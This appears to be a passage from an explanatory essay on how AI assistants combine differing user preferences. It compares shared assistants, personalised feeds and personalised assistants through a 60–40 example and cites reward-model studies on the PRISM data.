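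*P-GenRM* (2026) found no such penalty on PRISM. Its model was right on 65.3% of all judgements, and on 65.2% when every group counted equally regardless of size. The studies may disagree because they define groups differently, or because P-GenRM uses a better method. Small groups in PRISM may also want much the same things as large ones, in which case a model could serve them well without learning their particular preferences. That would fit with the results of Eldagla and colleagues, who found no useful personal differences in the same data.

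### Shared assistants, feeds and personalised assistants

To compare these systems using the 60–40 example, suppose A, B and C are now either three answers from an assistant or three videos for the top of a feed.

| System | What the 60% get | What the 40% get |
|---|---|---|
| Shared assistant, standard fitting | B, their second choice | B, their first choice |
| Shared assistant, majority vote on each pair | A, their first choice | A, their last choice |
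| Feed that predicts each person's taste correctly | A, their first choice | B, their first choice |
| Personalised assistant that does the same | A, their first choice | B, their first choice |

A shared assistant has to follow one policy for users who want different things, so some of them miss out whichever rule the company uses. The loss that Gölz and colleagues describe comes from this constraint. A feed that knew everyone's tastes would avoid that loss, because it can show each user something different. Ben's preferences affect Ana's feed only as evidence about what she would like, while in a shared assistant they also count against hers.

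In practice, a shared assistant is more flexible than it appears in the table. Ana can ask for a short answer, and the same model will give her one. It can also offer several answers at once, as Conitzer and colleagues suggest for questions people disagree on. But Ana has to know what to ask for, and the model learned what "short" means partly from other people's judgements.

For some decisions, a single answer for all users is better than a personal one. Whether an assistant helps someone make a weapon affects other people, so the user's taste should not decide it. Conitzer and colleagues compare having separate AI systems to friends splitting up to eat at different restaurants, but they point out that a national government may need one system for all its citizens, and that separate systems with different goals could come into conflict.

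A personalised assistant removes much of the need for compromise, but its answers still depend on other people's behaviour, as a feed does. Ana no longer has to share an answer with Ben, but the system still uses his judgements to predict what she wants. Her answers can change when other people's judgements change the components. If her tastes are rare, the system may incorrectly predict that she shares the majority's.

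Unlike a feed, which can only show Carla hurdy-gurdy videos that people have already made, an assistant can write her a new explanation of how to repair the instrument. Whether the explanation has the tone and level of detail she likes still depends on how well the patterns the assistant learned from other people fit her.
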